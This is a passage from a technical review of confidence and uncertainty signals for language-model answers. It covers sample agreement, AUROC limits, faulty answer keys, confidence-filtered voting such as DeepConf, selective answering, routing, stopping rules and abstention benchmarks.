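If Gemma could always rule out one wrong option, it would guess right a third of the time. The same accuracy would then imply that it answers only 8% of the questions correctly without guessing, and the limit would fall to 0.60, about what agreement already achieves. If instead it consistently gave the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions and guessed evenly when it had no consistent answer, it would have to get more questions right without guessing to reach an accuracy of 0.386. A score that could identify the consistent errors would then have a limit of 0.88. Agreement would reach only about 0.66, because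 the model repeats those errors as reliably as the correct answers it doesn't guess. All 16 of Althoubi's combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark stay below the simple limit, but that doesn't confirm the assumption behind it. The limit is useful for comparing benchmarks, but it isn't a firm maximum.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key usually hides an uncertainty signal rather than creating one, because confident right answers get graded as errors. Ding mentions a GPQA question on which all four models compared, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, chose D although the key is B. The models may share a mistake, or the key may be wrong.

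Santilli and colleagues work out what grading errors do when they don't depend on the uncertainty score. Let r be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and w the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5)(r + w − 1).

Grading errors that don't depend on the uncertainty score pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods doesn't change. Errors that depend on the score can change the ranking, as happens with ROUGE-L, whose errors vary with answer length.

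Even a few wrong answer keys can distort a comparison between two fairly accurate models. Suppose 5 of every 100 keys on MMLU-Pro are wrong, and Qwen3-8B gives the true answer to those five questions with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the grader marks about 17 answers wrong, of which 12 really are, so w is 0.71. Without reasoning, it marks 24 wrong, of which 19 really are, so w is 0.79. If agreement had a true AUROC of 0.90 in both modes, the measured values would be 0.78 with reasoning and 0.82 without. Faulty keys at that rate would explain about a quarter of the gap in the table. Pandey and colleagues' review of apparent errors, described earlier, also suggests that faulty keys can be common enough to matter.

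### Memorized questions, unfinished outputs and temperature

A model that saw a test question and its answer in training will tend to give that answer in every run. Its answers to other questions will vary more, so agreement between runs will predict correctness well on the test by separating memorized questions from new ones. That separation would not help a user whose questions are all new. Olmo 3's training data are public, which is partly why Althoubi included it. Researchers can check for the effect there by comparing the AUROC of agreement on test questions that appear in the training text with its AUROC on the rest. For models with private training data, the best substitute is to test on questions written after training ended. Comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off holds memorized material constant, but memorization may still inflate both AUROCs.

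Unfinished outputs mainly make length look like a better predictor of errors than it is. A model that reaches its token limit has written a very long trace and often has no answer, so the grader marks it wrong. Althoubi set a limit of 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of outputs reached it on MATH-500, but 8% to 11% of the reasoning models' outputs did on AIME. Qwen3-8B with reasoning made 200 errors in 720 attempts at AIME, and 56 of those were outputs with no answer, so more than a quarter of the errors that length seemed to predict were failures to finish. The comparison of reasoning on and off is less affected, because the share of outputs with a usable answer differed by less than two percentage points on every benchmark.

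Braun and colleagues excluded outputs that ended early or had no readable answer. This removes the artifact, but it may also remove the hardest cases. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, it left about 926 of Qwen3.5's 1,000 outputs and all of Gemma 4's, so the two models' results cover slightly different questions. Agreement scores also depend on how missing answers are treated. If five of eight runs never finish and the other three match, agreement is 1 if the unfinished runs are excluded and 0.375 if they are included.

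Temperature matters most in comparisons between models, because a lower setting raises agreement without changing the model. Braun and colleagues used the developers' recommended temperatures (1.0 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, 0.7 for Magistral), so differences in semantic entropy between those models may partly reflect temperature. Althoubi used 0.6 for every model, though that setting may suit some models better than others.

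### Controls in order

The early steps affect the data that the later ones use.

1. Fix the temperature, token limit, number of samples and rule for missing answers before looking at any correctness labels.
2. Grade by exact match where possible. Otherwise, check the grader against people, and review a sample of answers marked right as well as confident errors.
3. Report how many outputs have no usable answer, and give the results with and without them.
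4. Shuffle multiple-choice options between runs, measure agreement on the content of the options, and report the guessing limit with its assumption.
5. Compute AUROC within each dataset, and within each subject if there are enough questions, before averaging.
6. Report the AUROC of length alone, compare outputs of similar length, and measure what the score adds to a predictor that already uses length.
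7. Compare the score with a question-only predictor and with agreement among another model's answers.
8. Repeat the test on questions written after the model's training ended.

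## Do the signals improve decisions to answer, abstain or vote?

A confidence score that passes these checks is useful only if it improves decisions. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that, and voting is the clearest example. AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions, while voting chooses among answers to the same question. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones gives every sampled answer to a question the same weight, so a weighted vote has the same winner as an unweighted one.

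Even a score that varies between samples of the same question will rarely change the result of a weighted vote. If five of eight samples answer 12 and three answer 15, the answer 15 wins only if its average confidence is more than 5/3 times that of 12. With average confidences of 0.9 for 15 and 0.6 for 12, the ratio is 1.5, so 12 still wins.

### Weighting votes and filtering them

Althoubi compared plain majority voting with seven kinds of weighted vote, using eight samples per question. Six weighted the samples by a single signal, such as length or token entropy, and the seventh by a combination of all six, fitted to correctness labels. With eight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, no weighted vote was significantly better than the plain one. Even before correction, only five comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and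 chance alone would produce about 14.

Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. In the remaining 1,010 cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If exactly one of the two votes was right in each of those cases, weighting gained 569 right answers and lost 441, a net improvement of 0.2 percentage points across all cases. Agreement, one of the six signals, could not have helped, because it favours the answer that already has the most votes.

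Althoubi did not test filtering, which discards the least confident samples before the vote. Discarding a sample gives it a weight of zero, so filtering can overturn a lead that mild weighting can't. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a filtering method called DeepConf. At each position in a trace, it takes the k most probable next tokens and computes

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pⱼ.

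DeepConf measures confidence at each token as C, the negative mean log-probability of the k most likely tokens. C rises as the model becomes more certain, because a dominant first token leaves little probability for the others. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. In one version, a trace's score is the average of C over its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf samples 512 traces, keeps the 10% with the highest scores and takes a weighted vote among their answers.

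Weighting all 512 traces by their average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in 14 combinations of model and test, which agrees with Althoubi's result. Filtering had larger effects. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a plain vote of all 512 traces. BRUMO and HMMT are university-run mathematics competitions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
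|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | +6.6 | +5.1 | +0.1 | +14.3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.1 | +0.1 | −2.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 | −4.0 | not given |

DeepSeek-8B gained 5.5 points on average and the other two models about half a point each. The AIME and HMMT sets have only 30 problems each, so the largest gain amounts to about four problems. Fu and colleagues repeated each test 64 times with redrawn traces but the same problems, so the repeats don't show how the method would do on new problems. They attribute the losses to overconfidence in wrong answers and suggest keeping 90% of the traces as a safer choice. That setting seldom changed accuracy by more than a point.

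Weighting votes may work better when the weights are learned from correctness labels. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) describes a small network trained to predict from a trace's sequence of C values whether the trace is right. Weighting the votes of 128 traces by these predictions beat plain voting on several benchmarks. A trained score can be close to zero for a bad trace, so weighting by it can work much like filtering. The main tests used a single reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters.

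### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

A large vote lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens in two small models without reasoning training, using 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

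Both can happen at once because the gains are fewer but larger. Suppose a model has success rates of 20%, 20% and 50% on three questions, and the right answer is the model's most probable answer only on the third. Voting over a very large number of samples changes these rates to 0%, 0% and 100%. Accuracy falls on two of the three questions, but the average rises from 30% to 33%. Voting is therefore still better for someone who asks all three questions. The losses fall on questions that the model mostly gets wrong without voting. For example, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that voting lowered gpt-4.1-nano's accuracy by 9 points on GPQA questions where its single answers were right only about 13% of the time.

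Voting only where it helps would be better still. Someone who knew the best number of votes for each question could reach 48.6% with Qwen, although Bahuguna estimates that 2 to 5 points of that come from using the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score the result. Bahuguna tried to get some of this gain with a rule based on agreement between answers. The rule draws eight answers, returns the majority answer if at least six match, and otherwise uses 64 votes. With Qwen it scored 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always using 64 votes, and it made just as little difference with Llama.

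This rule had little chance of doing better than always taking a 64-answer vote. When six of eight answers match, the larger vote will usually pick the same answer, and when they don't, the rule takes the 64-answer vote anyway. Both branches therefore tend to return the model's most probable answer. Avoiding a harmful vote would require detecting that this answer is wrong, which agreement doesn't reveal. The rule did use fewer samples, about 40 per question instead of 64.

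Bahuguna also measured Qwen's certainty at the token where it gives its answer, as the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next-best letter. Across all questions, this margin exceeded 10 for 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Among answers to the same question, right ones were no more likely than wrong ones to exceed it (difference −1.4 points, 95% interval −5.0 to 2.2). Samples that disagreed with the majority still gave their own answer at median odds of at least 780 million to one. The preceding text apparently determines the choice before the model writes the letter.

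The reasoning trace may contain more information for choosing among answers to one question. Bahuguna cites an experiment in which Iwase and colleagues cut reasoning models' traces short and had the models complete them again. Traces that had reached a correct answer led to the same answer again more often than traces that had reached a wrong one. This tendency distinguished correct from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80.

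### Answering selectively

A system needs to compare questions to decide which answers to give and which to withhold. Pandey and colleagues built a two-stage system for this using their ratio of hedging phrases to checking phrases. The first stage accepts every answer whose trace contains no hedges. For the rest, the second stage rescales the ratio and the verbalized confidence using averages and standard deviations from 90 ungraded traces. It then subtracts the rescaled ratio from the rescaled confidence and accepts the answer if the result is at least zero.

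The first stage accepted 25.2% of the answers, and 96.3% of those were right. The two stages together accepted 70.7%, and 89.7% of those were right, compared with 80.5% of all answers. These figures imply that about 86% of the answers accepted in the second stage were right, as were about 58% of the withheld answers. Withholding this last group helps only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. The system is therefore an improvement for a user who can pass the withheld questions to an expert, but it could be worse than no system for someone who would accept a 58% chance of a right answer.

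The threshold of zero needs no labels, but the method does not guarantee 90% accuracy on other questions. The 90 traces came from the same three multiple-choice benchmarks as the test.

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, uses an even simpler gate. The gate samples five answers, computes the entropy of their distribution and withholds the majority answer if the entropy is above a threshold. Five answers can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so the threshold has at most seven useful settings.

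Arana and colleagues tested four models on 130 prompts. The entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.643 for GPT-4o, which made few errors. The AUROC was 0.680 on grade-school mathematics, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure is misleading because the entropy for those instructions measured variation in the pass-or-fail results of a program that checked whether each output complied, and anyone who can run that check already knows which outputs are wrong.

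The gate can also trigger another attempt instead of a refusal. Arana and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step only on prompts with high entropy. The models used fewer tokens than when they reasoned step by step on every prompt, and their accuracy was comparable.

### Sending hard questions to another model

Another option is to start with a cheap model and pass a question to a more expensive one when agreement is low. Ding simulated this on GPQA with three OpenAI models.

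| Policy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|
| Always gpt-4.1-nano | 0.30 |
| Always gpt-4.1-mini | 0.40 |
| Always gpt-4.1 | 0.33 |
| Route by agreement, best setting | 0.36 |
| Route at random, best setting | 0.34 |
| Always choose a model that is right, if there is one | 0.44 |

Routing by agreement did better than routing at random, so agreement provided useful information. But it did worse than always using gpt-4.1-mini, the middle model, because it sent the hardest questions to gpt-4.1, which cost more but was less accurate on this test. The choice of models is partly to blame, since no score can make it worthwhile to send a question to a worse model. But a developer needs correctness labels to find out which model is worse, and without them might assume that the more expensive model is better.

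### Moving a threshold to another model

A threshold chosen for one model may also fail on another. Althoubi fitted the combination of six signals to one family of models and applied it to others. In five of the six transfers, it ranked answers almost as well as it did within its own family, with an AUROC of 0.806 to 0.864 compared with 0.819 to 0.870. Calibration transferred much less well. A combination fitted to Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo 3, while one fitted to Olmo 3 had an ECE of 0.097. When confidence and accuracy differ by 34 points on average, a threshold of 0.9 could accept many wrong answers or reject many right ones.

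Turning on reasoning can also reverse the sign of a signal's weight in the fitted combination. For the same Qwen3-8B model, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. Althoubi concludes that with reasoning on, a more confident answer token predicts an error. The negative weight shows this only when the other five signals are held fixed, because the same signal could still predict correctness by itself. Either way, a developer who reused the weights from one mode in the other would give this signal the wrong sign.

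Combining signals also did not help on the four benchmarks that Althoubi had not used for fitting, where the average AUROC was 0.0003 lower than with agreement alone.

### Deciding how many samples to draw

Agreement is better suited to deciding when to stop sampling, because stopping early does not reduce accuracy if a larger vote would have returned the same answer, even a wrong one.

*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two stopping rules. One draws answers one at a time and stops when agreement passes 0.95. The other draws them in groups of five and stops when all five match. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, the chance that the next five answers will all be that answer is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it gives that answer 50% of the time, the chance is 3%.

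The first rule cut the average number of samples for Qwen2.5-7B from 40 to 11.3 on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, where the answers varied more, the rule still needed an average of 32.3 samples. Ding found that stopping at a consensus on the gpt-4.1 data cut the average from 50 samples to 19.8 and left the error rate unchanged.

*Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* sets the number of samples before drawing any. A linear probe reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question and predicts H, the entropy of the answers in bits. If the maximum number of samples is N, the method draws about

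1 + (N − 1) · H / log₂ N.

With a maximum of 40 samples and a predicted entropy of 2 bits, the model draws about 16 samples. The probe learns from 40 answers to each of 7,500 training problems. Nobody has to mark these answers, but generating all 300,000 takes considerable compute, which the savings from drawing fewer samples would have to offset.

The largest saving was 76.7% of tokens, for Gemma-3-4B on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 79.2% to 78.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the saving was 71.1% on MATH-500 with no change in accuracy, and 27.9% on AIME 2025 with one more problem wrong out of 30. Stopping rules sometimes used more tokens than drawing a fixed 40 samples. The rule that stops at 0.95 agreement used 15.8% more for Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025, probably because it rarely stopped early and had to resend the question for each new answer.

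None of these models has had reasoning training, but Fu and colleagues report that DeepConf reduced token use in three models that have. One version of DeepConf abandons a trace as soon as the model's confidence over a stretch of 2,048 tokens falls too low, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On four mathematics competitions, its stricter setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than sampling 512 complete traces. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.9 to +7.8 percentage points.

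### Questions the model cannot answer

Some questions can't be answered however many samples a model draws. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others omit essential information. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight or explains why it matters.

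Two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were trained from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training. Giving them more tokens raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them abstain even less. Their traces often included expressions of uncertainty before a definite final answer, so a method that reads traces might catch cases that can't be detected from the answer alone. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to abstain when it isn't.

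The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention, so part of the problem is a tendency to answer.

More recent figures concern questions that do have an answer, but one the model doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the test correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%. The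 firm's late-October results put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A more knowledgeable model can therefore give more wrong answers than a less knowledgeable one. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest answers about 24% of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 7% for a model that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest.

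AbstentionBench and AA-Omniscience both measure whether a model declines when it should, but not whether repeated sampling would have shown that it didn't know the answer. Suppose a question asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight. If the model assumes a different weight on each run, its doses will differ, and the low agreement could prompt the program to ask for the weight. But if it assumes 10 kg every time, it will answer 50 mg every time, and its agreement of 1 won't reveal that the weight is missing.
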